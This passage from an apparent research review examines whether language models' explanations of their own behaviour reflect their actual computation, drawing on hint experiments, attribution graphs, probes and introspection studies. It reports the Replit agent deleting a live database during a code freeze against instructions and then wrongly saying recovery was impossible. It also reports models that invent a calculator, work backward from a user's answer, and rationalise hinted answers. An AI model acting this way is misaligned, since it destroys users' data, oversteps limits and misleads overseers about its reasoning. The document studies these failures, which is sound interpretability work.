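The averages also include some bad failures. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15% of explanations led all five forecasters to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle cannot account for both answers. Each model answered each question only once, so chance might explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus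 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Explanations helped least on dilemmas of this kind, with a normalised gain of 6%, and most on a diabetes dataset, with 42.8%.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about later accounts. First, Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, so their figures combine explanations that could have shaped the answer with ones that could not. Second, explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped almost as much as the model's own. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could also supply.

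Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, obtained a less favourable result. They searched tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for unexpected behaviour, then had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find out what caused it. In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained that the line of code `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a random number from 2 to 9, when it actually picks one from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range, and in one of 30 when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

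Forecasters then judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. For two Qwen models, explanations requested after the answer did not improve the forecasts.

The timing of the explanations may explain the difference between the studies, but the cases differed too. Mayne and colleagues' models judged people described by a handful of named features, much like the tables of homes in Morris and colleagues' experiment, where people also reported accurately how much weight they gave each feature. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately collected behaviour that looked surprising. A plausible guess about the cause is more likely to be wrong in such cases, as it was in the situations that Nisbett and Wilson picked. An ordinary user's questions probably fall somewhere between these two kinds of cases.

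Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of their prompt edits. The trained models became substantially better at predicting whether an edit would change their own answer, including in hint tests that the training had not covered. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. The improvement in yes-or-no predictions could come from learning what generally changes language models' answers, and Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that it involves introspection.

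Researchers usually use other models to make the forecasts because they are cheap. Hong and Roth (2026) used human judges as well as models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe Hong and Roth's results as positive.

### The object that nobody was thinking of

A chatbot that agrees to play twenty questions will usually say that it has an object in mind. When it later names an object, the question is whether it had chosen one earlier at all. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that it had not. On their view, the model produces each answer on the fly, consistent with its earlier answers, and many objects remain possible until it names one.

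Their test requires only a button for regenerating a reply. The player gives up, asks the model to name the object, and then regenerates the answer from the same point. The model will sometimes name a different object that fits the previous answers equally well, which should not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that a transformer's internal state depends only on its fixed weights and the text so far. If two games have used exactly the same words, the states are the same, so they cannot make the secret a lamp in one game and a violin in the other.

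Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across the ten. In another condition, Shkolnikov added a sentence to the context saying that the model's secret choice was number 8, and the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

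The comparison matters because the argument from identical states rules out only a choice that varies between games with the same text. A model could still settle on 8 every time, and all the identical states would then contain that choice. But such a model should name 8 almost every time, as the models did when the text supplied the choice, so the spread of answers counts against this possibility. Consistent answers would not show that a model had settled on a number early, because a model that always names 7 may simply favour 7 whenever someone asks.

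Shkolnikov also let the random choice of words pick an option and put it into the conversation. The models stuck to that option in about 99% of continuations, and when asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons that fitted it. But the state before the question was exactly the same in games that ended with another option, so no reason in that state could have singled out this one. These reasons are a clearer case of post-hoc rationalisation than most of those from the choice-blindness experiments.

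Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a different question. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs for each number. An honest player who has chosen a number says yes to that number only. The probability of a yes to each number is then the probability of having chosen it, and the ten probabilities must add up to one:

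$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes}\mid\text{"Is it }i\text{?"})=1$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models denied nearly every number, so if they had chosen one, they almost always denied it too. A version of GPT-4o came close to the correct total for ten numbers, with 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the good result was apparently a coincidence.

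Their longer game provides weaker evidence. Models answered up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o got through only 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told GPT-4o what the object was at every step, it still succeeded in only 21% of games, and in 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of all the objects. Most of its contradictions in those games must have had another cause, which could also explain many of the contradictions in the original game.

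Baldelli and colleagues tested models as the host in hangman, who picks a word while a player guesses letters. After four turns, they split the conversation into separate copies. In one copy they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A consistent host should confirm the word it revealed and reject the rest. Four open models did this in 2 to 12% of games, and in 82 to 98% when the experimenters kept the models' private reasoning text from turn to turn.

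This task requires written text. Once the models had somewhere to record a word, they could choose one and stick to it. Their later reports of the word were trustworthy because they could read their own notes, so these games show grounding without internality. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote that the object could be recorded in a monologue hidden from the player.

Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model without private notes cannot both leave the player with several possible secret words and play consistently. The proof assumes that the same public conversation could fit either of two secret words. It doesn't cover a model that picks "jazz" in every game, because that model could answer every guess correctly while the player still had several words to choose from. The proof therefore has the same scope as the argument from identical states.

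During a game of hangman, a user asked GPT-5.1 whether it had stored a word, and it answered that it never had. The answer was presumably true, but a model can produce it from general knowledge of how chatbots work.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, describes how researchers at Anthropic examined activations in a smaller version of the game. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then reveal it. They could read "soccer" from the activations before the model answered, and when they replaced it with "rugby", the model reported that it had been thinking of rugby. The report therefore depended on an internal state that existed before the model wrote the word.

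This result is compatible with the guessing games. A state that comes before the answer may still come after the request to reveal the sport, and then it would not show that the model chose a sport when it was told to. If the same text leads to soccer every time, the model has a stable favourite, which the regeneration test cannot distinguish from a choice. Replacing "soccer" only at positions before the request would show whether the reply depends on an earlier state.

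### A coding agent explains a deleted database

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of software investor Jason Lemkin's company during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Lemkin questioned the agent and posted screenshots of its replies. According to Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and "panicked". According to Analytics India Magazine, it claimed that it had panicked after seeing an empty database and had assumed its command would be safe. It also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data.

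These statements differ in whether anyone could check them.

| The agent's statement | What could confirm or refute it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted live data | Replit's own investigation | Confirmed by its chief executive |
| It broke an explicit rule | Lemkin's instruction file | Matches the instruction he described |
| The data was beyond recovery | An attempt to recover it | False |
| It saw an empty database | A log of its queries and their results | Checkable from the log |
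| It panicked and assumed the command was safe | A record of its internal states | No such record |

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable" (SFist, 2025). The agent's claim about recovery was soon proved false. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the agent had called a rollback impossible but that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but on either account the data came back. The Stack found that Replit had written in its own introductory guide that a rollback would reverse database changes.

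The agent confidently made a false claim about something it could have looked up. The false claim alone doesn't show that the agent lied, despite several headlines to that effect, and Lemkin himself thought it might have been unaware of the options.

Nobody could check the motive the agent gave. A person might say "I panicked" after destroying a colleague's work, and a model trained on human writing would be likely to say the same whether or not anything like panic had affected its commands. The agent's mention of an empty database is more promising, because it could have read about that in its session record. But a log can show only that the agent received an empty result before it ran the command, not that the result led to the command or what the agent represented in between.

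### Where behaviour runs out

A refuted explanation may not be the one a model usually gives, because it is one random sample of what the model might have written. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models read a record and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Where the settings allowed a false answer, about one sampled answer in five was false, even though the models mostly gave the true answer a higher probability. An investigator who finds a false explanation should therefore ask for the explanation several more times from the same point.

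Confirming an explanation is harder. Suppose Gemma had explained its mistake about `randomNum` by saying that the names "max" and "min" misled it. The renaming experiment would support this, because changing the names nearly eliminated the mistake. But it wouldn't show whether Gemma had worked out a range from 2 to 9 internally and then described it, or had produced a sentence common for such functions without representing any range until it wrote the numbers. Renaming the inputs would remove the mistake in both cases.

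## Checking a model's explanations against its traced computation

Gemma's behaviour alone could not show whether it had worked out a range from 2 to 9 before describing one. Researchers can sometimes settle this by tracing the steps inside the model and comparing them with its explanation. But they also have to interpret the trace, so its usefulness for checking the explanation depends on how they produce it.

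### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Dallas graph. The layers of a transformer contain attention and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of artificial neurons that work on one position at a time. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs that is made of features, which are easier to interpret. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active on an average token.

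For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature $s$ contributes to each later feature $t$:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. For example, using invented numbers, if the "Texas" feature receives 6 units from the "Dallas" feature and 2 from everything else, three-quarters of its input comes from "Dallas".

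The contributions add up in this way only because the researchers hold attention fixed, using the weights that the original model gave each position on that prompt. They also add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the substitute and the original. With these corrections, the substitute exactly reproduces the original's output on the prompt, though it may compute it by a different mechanism. Without them, it is much less accurate. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the uncorrected substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult test prompts.

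A full graph can have millions of connections, so software keeps only the parts with the most influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 20% of what the graph explains. The researchers then label the remaining features, mostly by reading passages in which each one is active, and group similar ones by hand.

Researchers test the finished graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model, as they did in the Dallas example. They often suppress a group of features by reversing the sign of the features' activity. When Ameisen and colleagues removed single features, the measured effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the removed feature but much worse many layers after it.

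Lindsey and colleagues found the method useful on about a quarter of prompts, and even on those, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, it answered 95. The graph shows that the model worked on the size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. To estimate the size, features for numbers of roughly the right magnitude feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". For the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

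Neither path contains the answer, but together they determine it. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is three away. The next closest, 85, is seven away. Features from both paths promote 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features on the short prompt "calc: 36+59=". Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left "near 92" mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. This pattern did not hold when they suppressed the features for a final 9. The model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path.

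The table entry for "6 plus 9" also affects the model's predictions when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum. In a list of academic references, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that started in about 1960. The same feature was active, and replacing it with "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. This account is partly right, since the model did use something like "6 plus 9 ends in 5". But the graph contains no carried 1, and the account leaves out the model's estimate of the sum's size.

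Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, which usually describe the school method. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to make the right number more likely, whatever procedure produced that number. Neither process ensures that the explanation matches the procedure.

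This is a plausible interpretation, but the researchers traced how the model computed its answer, not how it produced its explanation. They know the explanation is inaccurate and infer from this that the model took it from human text. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar inference about the job-applicant ratings. Anyone who saw only "36 + 59 = 95" would probably describe carrying the 1, so the model's explanation contains the same error an observer would make.

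Other models also add and subtract without the school method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) found that four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, rely on a "bag of heuristics". When Llama 3 8B works out 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and another because it ends in 8. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the numbers that fit its pattern, so both raise the score of 158.

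Nikankin and colleagues found the relevant parts of the model by activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. For example, while the model worked on 226 − 68, they might insert one layer's activations from 21 + 17 and measure how far the output moved from 158 towards 38. They then kept these parts intact and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. The model retained 96% of its performance, measured on a scale based on the correct answer's score. Within the MLPs of the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

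A study that examined models' own neurons, without using a substitute model, produced results that agree with the Claude graph. This agreement is good evidence that the parallel paths are not a by-product of the substitute model, although the two studies looked at different models.

### Three calculations with different histories

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three chains of thought with the computation that produced them. In each, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a calculation before giving its final answer.

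The first problem required the square root of 0.64. The model's written steps used the square root of 64, and the graph showed that the model did compute this root and get 8, so the written steps matched the traced computation.

The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making up an answer without regard for the truth. They add that the model may have done something the graph missed, such as favouring digits that are common among cosines.

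In the third case, the user asked the model to compute the same cosine and multiply it by 5, adding that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which leads to 4. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, so the written steps run in the opposite order to the computation.

The evidence for this comes from the experiments that followed, because the number 0.8 alone could also come from a correct calculation. If the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. They also changed the answer that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model always found 8 and gave the correct final answer,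 despite some second-guessing.

Changing the suggestion is a hint experiment, which requires no access to the model's internals. It shows that the suggestion determined the answer. The graph indicates that the model used division to get from the suggestion to the answer, and the suppression tests support this. The evidence that the second answer was a guess is weaker, because it is only that no calculation appears in the graph, and the graph leaves out a great deal.

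### When the answer forms

A model asked about its reasoning may write that it considered the facts and then reached a conclusion. Researchers can check this order by training probes on the model's activations at successive points and finding the earliest point at which a probe can decode the answer.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, did this with small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each layer, position and variable on 10,000 puzzles and tested it on 2,000 others. They counted a value as present once a probe could read it correctly more than 90% of the time.

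On puzzles of this form, no probe passed that mark in any of nine models before the chain of thought began. The best probes for the final answer, A, were right 18 to 26% of the time before that point and at least 93% of the time during the reasoning. The intermediate value, B, was partly readable in advance, with probe accuracy of 29 to 67% depending on the model. Each value typically became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it.

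A model may encode a value in a form that a simple probe cannot read, so Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching. They kept the written steps the same and replaced activations with those from a puzzle with a different answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activations at the original problem statement had little effect on the final answer, but replacing them at the most recent written steps often changed it, so the model was apparently using its written work.

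*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) supports the same conclusion for school-level word problems. It reports that two Qwen 2.5 models had an accuracy of 1.5% when researchers made them answer before any reasoning, and that accuracy rose gradually as they were allowed more steps.

On easier questions, a model often seems to settle on its answer before writing out its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They trained probes on the last token before the reasoning and measured how often a probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 on sport. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where most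 of the models benefited from writing out their reasoning.

Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size did, and the reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the stated facts were correct but the conclusion did not follow from them.

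These answers could still change, however. On the anachronism questions, giving the models a misleading chain of thought reversed more than half of their correct answers. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may have detected a general concept such as "impossible" rather than a decision. They kept adding the direction up to and including the final answer, so some of the flips may have come from its direct effect on that last word. In the one reasoning model they tested, the probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

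The results are consistent with each other if models work out an answer as they write when the problem requires it, and otherwise often have one before they start. Kudo and colleagues explain the difference in much the same way. A model's later claim that it thought carefully, step by step, therefore deserves more trust for a long calculation than for a question about whether a footballer plays basketball.

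Probes can also detect the influence of a hint early. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for cases in which a model adopts a hinted answer and then argues for it without mentioning the hint. Probes that read the model's activations before it had written any reasoning predicted these cases as well as another language model did after reading the entire chain of thought.

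Probes that read activations after the reasoning did better still, but they cannot show when the model made its decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that such a probe may pick up content copied from the written explanation, so its agreement with the explanation doesn't show that the stated reason existed beforehand. In that paper's experiment, probes at the quarter, half and three-quarter points of the reasoning predicted the model's decision about as poorly as the input text did, with scores of 0.64 to 0.68. The probe at the end of the reasoning scored 0.976.

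### What the graphs leave out

The method holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. In the third calculation, Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

For some tasks, this gap includes the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for the answer "B" showed little more than that the model had taken information from option B. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Many hint experiments use multiple-choice questions, so the method may be least informative about the answers for which researchers have the best behavioural evidence.

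Error nodes also leave gaps in the trace. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitalization, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes, and nobody could trace what led the model to refuse.

The labels can also be wrong. In arithmetic, researchers can plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 to see exactly when it is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone. They had labelled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it was actually a feature for "6 plus 9". Most subjects don't allow such a complete check, and a researcher who expects a certain line of reasoning may read it into the labels.

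This worry is more serious because Lindsey and colleagues selected successful cases and had a clear guess about each chain of thought before they traced it. They point out that an auditor who did not know what to look for would have a harder task.

Two later projects try to make the search more automatic. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each written step and looks for "structural fingerprints" of the underlying reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words in a chain of thought to detect unfaithful reasoning. Both reduce the need to guess about each prompt, but they also build their graphs from substitute models, so they are subject to the same kinds of error.

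### When the test changes the mechanism

Researchers use suppression and patching to find out which mechanism a model uses without intervention. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that these interventions can themselves make the model switch to another mechanism.

Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in steps. Where the model's reasoning contained "511 + 30 =", they changed it to "611 + 30 =" and looked at the next number. A model that relied on the written step should continue with 641. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the altered text an average of only 39.3% of the time, which suggests that it did not rely on much of its written reasoning.

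But the model may have detected the error. When Kang and colleagues let it continue freely and read 60 of the results, it had explicitly corrected the mistake in 44. In six others, it made up extra steps to get around the mistake. After the researchers changed a step in 252 + 175, for example, it wrote "252 + 500 - 325" and arrived at the correct total of 427.

To find out whether noticing the error changed the computation, they concentrated on one step and controlled the model's attention.

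| Attention during the altered step | Followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from runs with an alteration | 14.7% |
| Copied from runs without an alteration | 73.3% |

The second row shows that copying attention alone does not make the model follow the altered number. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model normally relies on the step but shifts its attention elsewhere when the step looks wrong. If so, the simple test greatly underestimated how much the written reasoning mattered.

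Kang and colleagues studied only one kind of sum and edits to written reasoning, not attribution graphs. The suppression tests on Claude already hold attention at the values it has without suppression, which should prevent this kind of compensation. But holding attention fixed is artificial, and a model may compensate in other ways. The results should make researchers more cautious about a test that finds no effect, because a part the model normally uses can look unimportant when something else takes over.

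### When the account and the trace disagree

When a model's explanation conflicts with a trace, either could be wrong. The conflict is weaker evidence against the explanation if the tracing method often misses steps that happened or shows steps that didn't.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a method detects 70% of the steps a model uses and falsely reports 5% of those it doesn't. An investigator who starts with even odds that the model used a step should raise the probability to 93% if the trace shows it, but lower it only to 24% if the trace doesn't. Nobody has measured these rates for attribution graphs on ordinary prompts, but the graphs are incomplete, so a missing step is weaker evidence than one that appears and passes a suppression test. The backward division in the cosine problem is the stronger kind of evidence, and the missing calculation in the guess is the weaker kind.

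The carried 1 is also missing from the traced computation, but the most striking test of the addition graph doesn't rule out carrying. If suppressing the final 6 makes the model treat it as a 9, the school method also gives 98, since 9 plus 9 is 18 and the 1 still carries. Better evidence against carrying is that "near 92" stayed mostly intact when the last-digit path weakened, as expected if the size estimate did not depend on a carry.

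A sharper test would replace "6 plus 9" with a pair that has no carry, such as "1 plus 2". The school method would give 83, because the tens add up to only 8. The parallel paths would give 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92. If the model answered 83, its account would have been right about the carry, and the graph would have omitted it.

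## Testing whether a model knows more about itself than an observer could

Anyone could have guessed Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, so the explanation would have been no evidence of access even if it had been accurate. Under Nisbett and Wilson's standard, a report must be more accurate than an observer's. To apply this standard to a language model, researchers give an observer, which can be another model or a simple classifier, the same inputs and outputs that the model has, and often the same training examples. If the observer predicts the model's states or behaviour as well as the model does, the model's report is no evidence of access, because the model could have used the same information. The model may still have access that it fails to use on the task. If the model predicts better than the observer, it must have had some advantage, but the advantage need not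 be a record of its earlier processing.

### Predicting an answer before giving it

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers. A typical question asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The model had to answer without writing any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the original prompt in a separate conversation to see what it would write.

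Without training, the models did about as badly as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 such questions about itself, with the correct answers. They trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first, and tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in training.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. A lack of examples does not explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

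In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating memorised facts about its old answers.

We would expect all of these results if the model works out its answer internally and then extracts the property it was asked about. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and then pick out the "u". Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation and suggest it as a possible mechanism. A retrained model would simulate its new answers, which would explain why its predictions changed with its behaviour.

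Self-simulation also explains where the models failed. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character of a story, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A model can work out one word before it starts writing, but probably not a whole review. The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

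The experiment therefore counts against inference from the text and general knowledge, because the observer could have used both just as well. The model also had no stored state from an earlier run to read, because it had not yet answered the prompt, so recomputation is the remaining explanation.

### Near-copies as observers

An observer can also predict a model less accurately than the model predicts itself just because the observer is a different network. People asked how a stranger would finish a sentence tend to think of how they would finish it themselves, so they are best at predicting people who talk like them. GPT-4o and Llama complete many sentences differently, and each may have predicted the other badly for this reason. A fairer test would use an observer nearly identical to the model it observes.

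In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether a model's judgements about language follow its own probabilities. They compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

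$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

One measure is the difference between the natural-log probabilities a model gives two sentences, which is about 2.3 if it gives the first sentence ten times the probability of the second. The other comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its replies should follow them more closely than they follow the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

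The models did well on grammar whether judged by their replies or by their probabilities, but the two measures agreed poorly. Even within one model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. A model's replies followed the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones. After accounting for similarity, Song and colleagues found no extra match between a model's replies and its own probabilities. They got the same result when models chose the next word in a text, even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make all the models agree.

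So the replies give no evidence that the models read or recomputed their own probabilities, since the knowledge of English that similar models share is enough to explain them. But the prompts asked about English, not about the model's probabilities. A model that answers by considering the language, much as Byrne thinks people consider the world, doesn't need to use its probabilities. The result is strong evidence against treating a model's grammatical judgements as a measure of its probabilities, and weaker evidence against introspection in general. It doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models needed training before they could predict their own behaviour.

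### Preferences that nobody could guess

Morris and colleagues found that people could report how they weighed the features of a home, but they may have known their tastes beforehand. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training random preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each choice differed on five features, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all, without mentioning the weights.

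To check that the training had worked, the researchers had the models make new choices and calculated the weights that best fitted those choices. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and to report how heavily they weighed each feature, without stating their choice.

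| Comparison with the weights fitted to choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half.

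This further training also improved reports about 100 new decision-makers whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of access, because the models chose as those characters using what they already believed about them. Someone else who knew *Les Misérables* might also guess which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The training may have taught the models to express such guesses as accurate numbers.

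For the random preferences, the design rules out inference from general knowledge, which was not enough for the original models, and inference from visible choices, because separate conversations kept the models from seeing those choices. There was also no earlier decision in the conversation whose stored state they could read. They could have recomputed how Macbeth would weigh the options, or they could have reported the weights in a way that involved no decision.

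As with a model trained to take risks, training on Macbeth's choices may have separately taught the model to choose low ceilings and to report that Macbeth likes them, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. The report would then come from a description stored in the model's parameters, and would be accurate even if ceilings had played no part in the particular decision. The experiment could not distinguish such a report from one based on the decision itself, because it compared an average of ten reports with weights fitted to many choices, and both describe a general habit.

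Another model trained on the same choices could presumably learn Macbeth's tastes too. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same choices, so each one's reports would probably predict the other's weights fairly well. Singh and colleagues also point out that anyone who can collect the model's choices can estimate the weights without any report. Plunkett and colleagues measured the weights this way.

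An experimenter could test for knowledge of a particular decision by altering the activations so that ceilings counted for more in that decision only. This would not change a stored description of Macbeth, so a report that matched the alteration would have to come from somewhere else. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for computation that a model uses both to make a decision and to report on it. Finding such computation would be evidence against the report coming from a separately stored description, although a model that recomputed its decision in order to report on it would also reuse computation.

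### Labels computed from activations

Other experiments use a model's activations to define the correct answer. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. They showed Llama 3.1 8B a series of sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label of 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's activations for that sentence:

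$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \bar h\cdot d>c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over the sentence at one layer, $d$ is a direction in activation space, and $c$ is a cutoff. The model was not given $d$ and had to learn from the examples how to label a new sentence.

One direction was the best at separating moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked from most variation to least. The model learned the moral direction best, and the higher-ranked components better than the lower ones. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their activations.

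But a model can label a sentence along the moral direction just by classifying the behaviour as wrong or not. To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction, which produced a real direction in the model's activations that was unrelated to morality. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always giving the more common label.

For the principal components, classifiers given the same number of examples as the model matched or beat it. The classifiers were trained on embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for tokens before any layer has processed them, so they could use the words of a sentence but none of the model's later computation.

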